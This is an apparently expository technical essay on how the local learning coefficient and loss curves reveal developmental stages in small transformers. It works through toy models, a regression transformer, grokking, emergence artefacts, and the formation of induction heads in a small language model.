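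However, the switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in the ordinary training runs. Chen and colleagues explain that a Bayesian switch need not have a counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They propose that every transition in training does have a Bayesian counterpart, but their analysis of two observed transitions was inconclusive. At highly degenerate points, the estimator gave negative LLCs without further tuning, although it still ranked the solutions correctly.

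The size of a change in the LLC does not always show what a network has learned. Moving from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with one positive bias raises the exact LLC by 1.5, and so does moving from the plain pentagon to the hexagon. In the first case the network has only learned to output the sixth input's average value, 1/12, while in the hexagon it has learned to respond to the input itself. If the sixth arrow was zero in the pentagon, no rescaling could have produced that response, so the hexagon contains a new computation in the sense used here. Only the arrows and biases show which of the two changes took place.

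### A component that grows stronger

An even smaller example separates the appearance of a component from its growth. Suppose a network has to learn the matrix $s\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions in the plane and $s$ is the strength of the connection between them. The network represents its answer as $ab^\top$, with two numbers in $a$ and two in $b$. Its loss is the total squared error over the four entries of the matrix:

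$$L(a, b) = \lVert ab^\top - s\,uv^\top \rVert^2$$

If $s = 0$, the network reaches zero loss by setting $b$ to zero and leaving $a$ free. The loss near this solution is $\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert b\rVert^2$. It is quadratic in the two components of $b$, each of which contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is 1. The LLC is also 1 where both vectors are zero, but with a multiplicity of 2.

If $s$ is positive, $a$ must line up with $u$ and $b$ with $v$, and their lengths must multiply to $s$. The only free direction left is to lengthen $a$ and shorten $b$ by the same factor. The loss is quadratic in the other three directions, so the LLC is 3/2. This holds for every positive $s$, so the exact LLC depends on whether the component is present, not on how strong it is.

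If estimates had the same property, the LLC would be close to an ideal test for new computations. But a sampler works at a finite resolution. Suppose it keeps the length of $a$ within a fixed range above zero, lets $b$ vary freely, and localisation has no other effect. For any given $a$, the two directions of $b$ contribute 1 to the estimate, and the best $b$ leaves an error of $s^2\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $u$. The estimate is therefore

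$$\hat\lambda = 1 + n\beta s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sin^2\theta], \qquad p(\theta) \propto e^{-n\beta s^2 \sin^2\theta}$$

The estimate stays near 1 when $n\beta s^2$ is tiny, because pointing $a$ in the wrong direction adds almost no penalty. Once $n\beta s^2$ is large, $a$ must stay close to the line through $u$, and this constraint adds the missing 1/2.

| Strength $s$ | Exact LLC | Estimate at $n\beta = 100$ | Estimate at $n\beta = 10{,}000$ |
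|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At $n\beta = 100$, the estimate rises from 1.00 to 1.60 as the strength grows from 0.01 to 0.2, even though the component is present throughout. The estimate slightly overshoots the exact value before settling. Increasing the strength another fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, barely changes it. Reweighting can therefore raise the estimated LLC, but even a large reweighting can leave it almost unchanged. Repeating the estimate at several values of $n\beta$ would help, because in this example an existing weak component shows up at the finer resolution.

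The table compares minima for different targets. During training, the target stays the same while the network approaches it. If the target strength is 1 and the network has reached 0.1, its loss is 0.81 and it isn't at a minimum. Most checkpoints in a real training run aren't at a minimum either.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The volume definition of the LLC does not apply away from a minimum, because some parameters near the checkpoint have a lower loss. A sampler started at the checkpoint can move to those parameters. If the average loss of its samples falls below the checkpoint's loss, the LLC estimate is negative, even though the exact LLC cannot be negative.

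Recent papers treat a negative LLC estimate as a sign that something has gone wrong. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) interprets it as evidence that the sampler reached a substantial volume of better parameters, so the starting point was not a true minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the same failure as the sampler training the model, which can happen when localisation is too weak. Recent accounts, including *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still define the LLC only at a local minimum.

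Hoogland and colleagues found that strong enough localisation gave stable LLC estimates at every stage of training. They call it surprising that the method works far from a minimum and leave the explanation to future work. They raise the possibility that each checkpoint is at a critical point of some other function, and that the sampler measures that function's LLC rather than the loss's.

Strong localisation also changes what the estimate measures. If the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the loss, the samples form a nearly round cloud with variance $1/\gamma$ in each direction. Writing $g$ for the slope of the loss at the checkpoint and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes approximately

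$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) - \frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The first term measures average curvature, on which the exact LLC doesn't depend. The second comes from the remaining slope and lowers the estimate. A curve of such estimates could level off while the network was still developing, because changes in the curvature and the slope offset each other. Real samplers lie between this extreme and the ideal case, so a smooth, stable curve is weaker evidence of a pause in development than it looks. A researcher can test a plateau by repeating the estimates with weaker and stronger localisation and checking whether the plateau stays in place.

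The LLC depends on the size of the neighbourhood even in theory. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can't raise the LLC, because the most degenerate solution it contains determines the value. Two researchers can therefore get different LLCs for the same checkpoint if they use neighbourhoods of different sizes.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the perturbed network's output probabilities differ from the original's. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum and the method needs no separate localising term. The new measure differs from the LLC because it concerns changes that preserve the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, instead of changes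 that keep the loss low.

*From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarks samplers on parameters of deep linear networks whose LLCs have exact formulas. These parameters are also solutions, so a sampler's accuracy on them doesn't establish what its estimates mean in the middle of training.

### Simplification in a regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, in which the LLC fell for most of the run. Unlike the small language model, this transformer has MLP layers. Each training sequence has its own hidden vector $\mathbf{t}$, drawn at random. The network receives random inputs $x_k$ and answers $y_k$, which equal $\mathbf{t}\cdot x_k$ plus noise. It has to predict each answer from the pairs before it, so it must work out $\mathbf{t}$ from the sequence.

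| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions shrink towards zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | The network learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalisation weights collapse, and outlying inputs become harder |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
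| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In LR1, the network learns the best prediction it can make without using the earlier pairs. The hidden vectors average to zero, so that prediction is zero for every input. The mean square of the network's predictions falls to 0.1 shortly after the stage ends, below the noise variance of 0.125. In other runs, which trained on a fixed set of hidden vectors, the predictions first moved towards those given by the average vector.

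The model develops in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the input, during LR2. Rescaling a predictor that always returns zero can't produce regression, so LR2 resembles the move from bigram statistics to induction. The LLC can't show whether a weak form of regression already existed at step 1,000. LR2 also includes other kinds of change. Near its end, the token and position embeddings begin to collapse into a smaller space, and several attention heads settle into patterns that don't depend on the input.

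The LLC then falls by 56.4 over LR3 and LR4, a third of what it gained in the first two stages. The loss keeps falling, but these two stages account for less than 5 percent of its total decrease. Most of the structural change that Hoogland and colleagues found involves layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at each position to a standard size and multiplies every component by a learned weight. In the last normalisation module, a large fraction of these weights go to zero, and the weights that convert the residual stream into a prediction collapse at the same time, so the prediction ends up depending on a handful of components. In LR4 the collapse reaches earlier modules, particularly the one before the first attention layer.

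A component with a weight of zero has no effect on what follows, so any parameter that acts only through that component has no effect either and contributes nothing to the LLC. If each such parameter had previously contributed the full 1/2, a fall of 56.4 would correspond to about 113 of the 50,000 parameters losing their effect. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC.

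This is a clear case of the LLC changing because the network becomes simpler. As the network loses structure, its main ability improves slightly on typical sequences. But its in-context learning gets worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, most visibly when the inputs have more than three times their normal variance. Someone who tested only typical sequences would conclude that the network had become simpler without getting worse at anything.

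The collapse coincides with worse performance on large inputs, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other. A researcher could take the checkpoint at step 320,000, restore the normalisation and output weights from step 40,000, and test large inputs again. If performance recovered, the rest of the network would have kept the more robust mechanism, and training would only have reduced its effect on the output. If performance didn't recover, the mechanism might be gone or might have changed too much to work with the old weights.

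The four boundaries in this run also differ in kind. The LLC peaks at step 40,000 and reaches a trough at step 320,000, while the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 126,000 are shoulders, so they depend on the tolerance. The one at 126,000 falls in the middle of the normalisation collapse, dividing what may be a single process. Hoogland and colleagues found the same five stages with five different random seeds, so this boundary isn't an accident of one run. Even a reproducible boundary can therefore have the same kind of change on both sides.

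The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is too small to interpret on its own. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the sampling with different seeds, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2.

### Curvature and other measures

Researchers often describe the flatness of a solution with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and its trace is their sum. The trace can change even when the network still computes the same function. In the matrix example with a strength of 1, the trace is $4(\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2)$, which equals 8 if both vectors have length 1 and about 400 if $a$ has length 10 and $b$ has length 0.1. The product $ab^\top$ is the same in both cases, and so is the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that the exact LLC doesn't change under any smooth, reversible change of parameters that preserves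 the loss.

The Hessian also doesn't capture terms above second order. At the origin, the losses $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^4$ both have a zero Hessian, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

Hoogland and colleagues measured curvature in the regression transformer using the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, and then curvature began to rise at about step 120,000. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. This shows that the LLC contains different information, but it doesn't show that the LLC's boundaries are correct, because the comparison treats them as the standard. Performance on outlying inputs starts to decline after step 40,000, and this separate finding is better evidence for the boundary there.

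Other measures that need little compute have done better than the Hessian. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and only much later starts to get new ones right. It compares the LLC with spectral measures, which identify directions that the network's activations or gradients barely use. The spectral measures clearly distinguished networks before grokking from those after it in both reported tasks. The LLC did so in one task, but the difference was marginal in the other (p ≈ 0.05). Each LLC estimate took the equivalent of 4,400 forward and backward passes, whereas the spectral measure that needed the least compute took one forward pass plus one matrix decomposition per layer.

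The loss curve requires no extra computation, because training already produces it. It clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 in the regression run, but the boundaries Hoogland and colleagues found with the LLC in the language model are harder to see in the loss.

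## What a bend in the loss curve shows

Researchers often place a stage boundary at the inflection point in the middle of a sudden drop in the loss. A mechanism that has been growing smoothly since the first training step can produce such a drop, even though it looks like the moment when the network learns something new.

### A sudden drop from smooth growth

Suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by both. It has to learn to return the input unchanged, so the product $p = ab$ should be 1, and the loss is

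$$L = (ab - 1)^2$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each parameter moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss. Here $a$ changes at the rate $2b(1 - ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $2a(1 - ab)$. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4p(1 - p)$$

While $p$ is small, it grows exponentially, and the growth slows as $p$ approaches 1. The table shows a network that starts at $p = 0.0001$.

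| Time | Product $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 2.13 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

In the first unit of time the product $p$ grows more than fiftyfold, but the loss falls by only about 1 percent. The product reaches one half at $t = 2.30$. The loss falls fastest a little earlier, at the inflection at $t = 2.13$, because its rate of fall is $8p(1-p)^2$, which is largest at $p = 1/3$. The same equation governs the product's growth before and after the inflection, where the network performs the same multiplication as at the start, about 3,300 times more strongly.

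The position of the inflection depends on the starting values. If $p$ starts at one millionth, it reaches one half at $t = 3.45$ instead of 2.30, although the drop takes just as long. The flat part also depends on how the network represents the product. With a single parameter $p$ and the loss $(p-1)^2$, the loss would fall exponentially from the start, with no inflection. So two networks that can compute the same functions may differ in whether their loss curves show a boundary.

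### Parts that depend on each other

An attention head works only if its query, key, value and output matrices are all roughly right. While one of them is far off, improving the others hardly lowers the loss, so training improves them only slowly.

As a crude picture of this, replacing the two parameters with four makes the plateau much longer without slowing the drop. Each parameter starts at 0.1, so their product again starts at 0.0001. The product now obeys $dp/dt = 8p^{3/2}(1-p)$ and takes until $t = 24.9$ to reach one half, almost eleven times as long as with two parameters. It climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 0.90 units of time, slightly faster than the 1.10 it needed before.

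In this picture the parts differ only in strength, but the parts of a real network also have directions, and a vector that points the wrong way is not a weak version of the right one. The matrix example used earlier for the LLC includes both. The target is $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and the network represents its answer as $ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are now vectors. Under gradient flow,

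$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\left[(v \cdot b)\,u - \lVert b \rVert^2 a\right]$$

and $b$ follows the matching equation. The first term turns $a$ towards $u$, but only as strongly as $b$ already points along $v$. The second term shrinks whatever $a$ happens to contain.

Suppose the vectors have 100 components. A random vector then has, on average, 1 percent of its squared length in any given direction. Let $a$ and $b$ both start with length 0.1 and exactly this much overlap with their targets, with the same sign. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the network's matrix and the target, treating each matrix as one long vector. It equals 1 when the network's matrix is a scaled copy of the target, and the equations give

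$$c(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 99e^{-4t}}$$

Multiplying the network's output by the best constant can bring the loss down to $1 - c^2$, so researchers can apply the amplification test at any point in training.

| Time | Actual loss | Lowest loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At $t = 1.5$ training has removed only 7 percent of the initial loss, but rescaling the network's output would remove 64 percent. The loss falls fastest at about $t = 2.15$, when rescaling would remove 96 percent. So the network learns the right direction during the plateau, and the visible drop comes mostly from its output getting stronger.

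Even within the same drop in loss, what appears to have changed therefore depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares. The network at $t = 2.5$ is almost entirely a reweighting of the network at $t = 2$, but it does something that no rescaling of the network at $t = 0$ could produce.

Simulations of larger versions of this problem also show that the plateau depends on more than the task. With 100-dimensional vectors and a target made of 100 independent directions, the plateau disappears under ordinary gradient descent, because the random starting vectors already cover every direction. The plateau came back in a few trials with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately.

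### Skills learned one after another

A target with several independent directions can produce several drops. If a direction has strength $\sigma$, the equation for its product becomes $dp/dt = 4p(\sigma - p)$, and the network reaches half the required strength at

$$t = \frac{1}{4\sigma}\ln\left(\frac{\sigma}{p_0} - 1\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting value. With $p_0 = 0.0001$, directions of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 reach this point at 0.86, 2.30 and 4.26. The loss falls in three steps, although all three products have been growing since the beginning. Andrew Saxe and colleagues studied dynamics of this kind in deep linear networks.

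Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, apply similar mathematics to networks that learn separate skills. Their model is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k(x)$$

in which each $g_k$ is a complete skill that they built in beforehand. Training can change only the strengths $a_k b_k$, so everything the model learns is reweighting. Each strength $R_k = a_k b_k$ nevertheless follows an S-shaped curve,

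$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta q_k S T}}$$

where $S$ is the target strength, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of training steps and $q_k$ the share of examples that use skill $k$. If two skills start equally weak and one comes up a fifth as often, it takes five times as long to emerge.

Nam and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary two-layer network of width 1,000. In each example, control bits select one of five tasks. Each task is to determine whether its own three bits, out of 32, contain an odd or even number of ones. The network had none of these skills built in, so it had to learn which bits mattered and how to combine them. Nam and colleagues fitted a single parameter of their model to the network's first skill, and the model predicted when the other four would emerge.

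The same formula describes both a model that had all five skills from the start and a network that had to construct them. This is the clearest reason not to infer a new computation from the shape of a learning curve. The curves help predict when a skill will appear, but a researcher has to look inside the network to find out whether training built the skill or only strengthened it.

### From a 4-gram rule to an induction rule

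The same dynamics can produce an abrupt shift from n-gram prediction to induction. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang et al., 2024) proves this for a simplified two-layer attention-only transformer. The model receives a sequence of $L$ random numbers and has to produce two outputs. The first is a copy of the number two places before the last, which is the simplest rule that needs a 4-gram. The second is the output of an ideal induction head, which is an average of earlier numbers, each weighted more heavily the higher the number before it scores against the last number. A constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the 4-gram output relative to the induction output.

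The first layer has one trainable parameter, $\rho$, which controls how strongly attention favours nearby positions. In a long sequence, the position just before the current one receives a share $1 - e^{-\rho}$ of the attention. Wang and colleagues train this layer first and show that $\rho$ grows without limit. The share rises from about 1 percent at $\rho = 0.01$ to 99 percent at $\rho = 4.6$, so in this model even the previous-token head develops by strengthening a preference that was there from the start.

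They then freeze the first layer and train the second, which goes through four phases:

- The 4-gram part of the loss falls below 1 percent of its initial value, while the induction part stays above 99 percent.
- The induction part remains on a plateau.
- The induction part drops suddenly to below 1 percent.
- Both parts converge towards zero.

The parameter $w$ that sets the induction head's matching strength grows exponentially all through the plateau. The plateau's length is proportional to

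$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L \ln(1/w_0)}{w_*^2}$$

where $w_0$ is the small initial value of the parameters and $w_*$ is the value that $w$ has to reach. Doubling the length of the sequence doubles the plateau, and so does reducing $w_0$ from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes of the delay. The matching score contains the product of a query parameter and a key parameter, so it grows slowly from small values, just as $ab$ does in the first example. The 4-gram head depends directly on its position parameter, so it doesn't have this slow start. The induction output also contributes less to the initial loss, by a factor of roughly $\alpha^2 L$, so training improves it more slowly.

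The shift to induction in this model is a reweighting by the definitions used here. When the second layer starts to train, its induction head already compares the current number with the number before each candidate position, and training only has to sharpen the comparison. The comparison is already there because Wang and colleagues reduced each attention head to the few parameters it needs for its job. In an ordinary transformer, both layers train at once, and training has to find the connection between them among all the directions in the residual stream. The theorem proves that strengthening alone can cause an abrupt shift from n-grams to induction, but it doesn't establish that this happens in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues or in the transformers that show similar plateaus when they learn Markov chains.

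### Grokking and the late jump

In all these examples, the loss falls as soon as the growing mechanism becomes strong enough. In grokking, however, a network can keep performing poorly on new examples even after it has formed a mechanism that would solve them.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network operates. They had trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The network had learned to represent numbers as rotations at a few frequencies and to add them by combining the rotations. The researchers could therefore compute progress measures at every checkpoint, including the loss when only these frequencies contributed to the output and the training loss after removing them.

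The measures divided training into three phases. The network first memorised the training examples. It then gradually formed the rotation circuit, but its performance on new sums improved little. In the final phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, weight decay (a rule that constantly shrinks all parameters) removed the memorised answers, and performance on new sums improved abruptly.

Suppose that, on a new sum, the circuit adds 5 to the logit of the right answer and memorised material adds 10 to the logit of a wrong one, so the network gives the wrong answer. If the memorised contribution fades to 4, the network gives the right answer, although the circuit hasn't changed. A researcher who compared checkpoints from immediately before and after this jump in accuracy would find the circuit in both. The jump would mark a simplification of the network, and the new computation would have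 formed earlier.

This kind of delay requires a gap between a network's performance on training examples and on new ones. Nam and colleagues gave their networks fresh examples at every step, so their S-curves need another explanation. A language model that sees most of its text only once is closer to their case than to Nanda's. Nanda's measures also required detailed knowledge of the algorithm the network had learned, which researchers rarely have for a larger network.

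### Metrics that create jumps and averages that hide them

Some jumps come from the way researchers score a network. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities reported to emerge suddenly in large language models may be artefacts of the metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and earns a point only if all ten tokens are right. If it gets each token right with probability $r$, independently of the others, its expected score is $r^{10}$.

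| Probability per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement in predicting single tokens comes before the score rises much above zero. Counting only the network's top choice also hides gradual improvement. Suppose bigram statistics favour a wrong token by 3 logits. Increasing a copying head's contribution to the right token from 2.9 to 3.1 logits then raises accuracy from zero to 100 percent. If those two tokens are the only serious candidates, the probability of the right one rises only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

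Plotting probabilities or losses instead of accuracy removes this artefact, but some jumps remain. Nam and colleagues used squared error, which has no threshold, and the skills in their network still emerged along S-shaped curves.

Averaging the loss over many skills can instead hide the emergence of each one. In the model of Nam and colleagues, skill frequencies follow a power law. Skill $k$ appears in a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ now sets how steeply the frequencies fall. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and equal starting strengths, the second skill takes about 3 times as long to emerge as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The loss falls in visible steps when there are only a few skills, but with very many the steps merge into a smooth curve proportional to $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, or $T^{-0.375}$ for this $\alpha$, even though each skill still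 emerges along its own S-curve.

A language model's average loss can hide a large drop on a small share of tokens in the same way. If repeated names made up 2 percent of the tokens and the loss on them fell from 5 nats to 1, the average loss would fall by only 0.08. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the loss fell by 0.18, more than twice as much, during the 2,000 steps in which previous-token heads formed. A researcher would need to plot the loss on repeated names separately to see it fall.

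The size of a drop in loss is no better a guide to what happened inside the network. The same model's loss fell by 0.40 in the stage when induction heads formed and by 0.34 in the final stage, when Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. The curve was flatter in the final stage because that stage lasted 33,000 steps, compared with 8,500 for the earlier one.

### Component dependencies or phase transitions

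If plateaus and drops naturally occur when some parts of a network depend on others, the stages that Hoogland and colleagues reported may not need a special theory. A critic argued this in the online discussion of Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an informal guide to the theory behind the LLC. The critic said they knew little about that theory but thought that these dependencies explained the results completely and made stronger predictions.

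On this account, the network learns bigrams first because it doesn't yet use information about position. Once it uses that information, it can learn common sequences of two to four tokens. Later it develops a head that attends to the previous token, which allows heads that do something like induction to form. Each ability can develop only after the parts it needs are in place, and then it grows quickly.

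The critic also doubted that clean stages would still appear in larger networks. The behaviours that matter most might involve a large share of the parameters and a huge number of small transitions, which would average out into something messier. The known transitions also aren't especially sudden, since they seem to take up more than about 5 percent of training on a logarithmic scale. The induction-head stage fits that estimate, as it lasted from step 8,500 to step 17,000, or 6.4 percent of the logarithmic distance from step 1 to step 50,000.

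The mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguished two meanings of "phase transition". In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss influences training for some time, and then another does. A Bayesian transition is the switch between regions that the free energy formula predicts. Murfet wrote that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

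The critic accepted that the toy examples with dependent parts are dynamical transitions. In $(ab-1)^2$, the origin is a critical point, and the plateau is the time the network spends near it. So the two sides agree about the dynamics more than their vocabulary suggests. But only strengthening an existing computation also qualifies as a dynamical transition, so calling a stage boundary a dynamical transition doesn't settle whether the network gained a new one.

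A Bayesian transition also requires, by Murfet's condition, that the later solution have a higher LLC than the earlier one. If the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the formula gives it a lower free energy at every sample size, so it never overtakes the earlier one. In the language model, the estimated LLC rose by 8.62 during the induction-head stage, which meets the condition. During the previous-token stage it fell by 1.57 while the loss also fell. Taken at face value, those estimates rule out a Bayesian transition at the previous-token stage, when the network built the first half of the induction circuit.

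A researcher involved in the stage measurements replied to the critic by pointing to stages that the loss curve barely shows. In mid-2023, the researcher had predicted from the free energy formula that some networks would have periods when the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. The team later found one such stage in the language model and two in the regression transformer. The researcher conceded that some other quantity, such as the size of the normalisation weights, might reveal the same changes, but doubted that anyone would know to look at it among thousands of candidates.

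This reply is a good argument for measuring the LLC. If parts wait for each other and then grow together, the loss should drop, but there is no particular reason to expect a long simplification with hardly any drop. However, the reply doesn't weaken the critic's explanation of the induction-head stage, because the loss fell and the LLC rose there, as expected under both accounts. Later work that estimates the LLC for one attention head at a time partly answers the objection about many simultaneous transitions.

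The dependency in the induction circuit appears in its matching score, $e(t_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K M\, e(t_{j-1})$, where $M$ is the previous-token head's contribution. If $M$ is close to zero, changing the induction head's key matrix $W_K$ has almost no effect on the score, so training barely moves $W_K$ towards matching. A researcher could test the critic's account by giving an early checkpoint a working previous-token head. Experiments on the subcircuits of induction heads have intervened during training in a related way. If the dependency causes the delay, induction should develop sooner than in an unmodified run. If it appears before any further training, the change was a recombination. If it appears sooner but still takes many training steps, the lack of a working previous-token head was delaying a match that the network still had to learn.

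## Tracking the shift from bigrams to induction heads

The LLC curve of the 3-million-parameter language model has plateaus at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues computed seven progress measures throughout training to find out what the network learned between these plateaus. Three are based on the network's predictions, and four on its attention heads and use of position.

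| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Position starts to matter, and common three- and four-token sequences become easier |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
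| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Two second-layer heads begin to match repeated tokens |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The middle boundaries are hard to see in the loss because, on a logarithmic time axis, it falls at almost the same rate through LM2, LM3 and LM4. Each doubling of training steps lowered the loss by an average of 0.43 nats in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4. The estimated LLC, by contrast, peaks at step 6,500 and reaches a trough at step 8,500. The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are only shoulders in the rising LLC curve.

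### Step 900: the limit of bigram prediction

The bigram score measures how closely the network's predictions follow bigram statistics. At a position where the current token is $t$, it is

$$B = -\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t' \mid t)\,\ln p(t')$$

where $\tilde q(t' \mid t)$ is the share of cases in the training data in which $t'$ follows $t$, and $p(t')$ is the probability the network gives to $t'$ at that position. Hoogland and colleagues averaged the score over 5,000 positions. It is lowest when the network reproduces the bigram table exactly. The network came closest around step 900, when its score was only 0.3 nats above that minimum. On a geometric average, weighted by how often each token follows, it then gave the next token 74 percent of its bigram probability.

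The score gets worse after step 900, but the network may not have forgotten bigrams. A network that correctly predicts "urs" because "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text departs from bigram statistics, which raises its score. The score therefore shows when the network most resembled a bigram predictor, but not whether the later network still contains the bigram table.

To test whether the model used position, Hoogland and colleagues set the learned position vectors to zero and measured the loss at 13 places in the text, from the first token to the thousandth. This made almost no difference at any of them until step 900, after which it made the predictions worse. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2 percent of the vectors' variance, compared with the roughly 61 percent expected if each vector differed from its neighbour by a random step. The positions then lay roughly along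 a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

The n-gram score tests whether the network used this ability on familiar sequences:

$$\text{n-gram score} = \frac{\text{average loss on the } n\text{th token of ordinary text}}{\text{average loss on the last token of common } n\text{-grams}}$$

To find common n-grams, Hoogland and colleagues used the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Its roughly 50,000 entries come from repeatedly merging frequent pairs, so the early entries are common pieces of text. The researchers split these entries into tokens from their own smaller vocabulary and kept the first 1,000 of each length. Dividing by the loss on these sequences separates learning them from a general improvement in using context, because the score stays the same if both losses halve. For sequences of three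 and four tokens, the score improved greatly during LM2.

The measurements favour a new computation at step 900, since rescaling a bigram table can't make its predictions depend on the token before last. They don't show whether some heads already attended slightly more to recent positions, a tendency that training then strengthened. Setting the position vectors to zero can't reveal such a tendency, because an ablation only detects what already affects the loss, but enlarging them at step 900 might.

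Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. Its bigram score, use of position and n-gram scores changed at the same step as in the two-layer model, but its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. The same change in behaviour can therefore follow a fall in the LLC in one network and a rise in another.

### Connections made before the circuit

The composition score measures how strongly a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to. For K-composition, the kind an induction circuit uses, it is

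$$C = \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K M\rVert}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert}$$

As in the matching score, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $M$ to the earlier one. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, two unrelated heads would typically score about 0.06. If each head worked in 32 dimensions, and the later head read equally from exactly the 32 that the earlier head wrote to, the score would be 0.18.

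Multiplying either head's matrices by a constant leaves $C$ unchanged, so strengthening a whole head can't raise the score, although strengthening one of several mechanisms inside a head still can.

The two future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2. The finished circuit's attention patterns developed much later. Previous-token attention grew mainly after step 6,500, and prefix matching mainly after step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that training laid the circuit's foundations before the circuit measurably affected the network's outputs or attention patterns. This gives good reason to doubt that the induction circuit began at the boundary before LM4. It also complicates the recombination explanation, because some connections seem to have formed before the previous-token attention they later serve.

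The early connections weren't specific to the future circuit, though, because the future induction heads at first also composed with first-layer heads that never joined it. Those composition scores fell later in training. The composition score also doesn't show what a connection does. If the later head's query matrix were rotated so that every token matched the wrong partner, $C$ would stay the same and induction would fail.

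The early connections may therefore have served another purpose. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports that at step 8,500 the previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps. To find out what a connection did during LM2, a researcher could cut only the path from a first-layer head to a future induction head's keys. If multigram prediction got worse and induction on random pairs didn't, training probably reused an existing connection for a new purpose.

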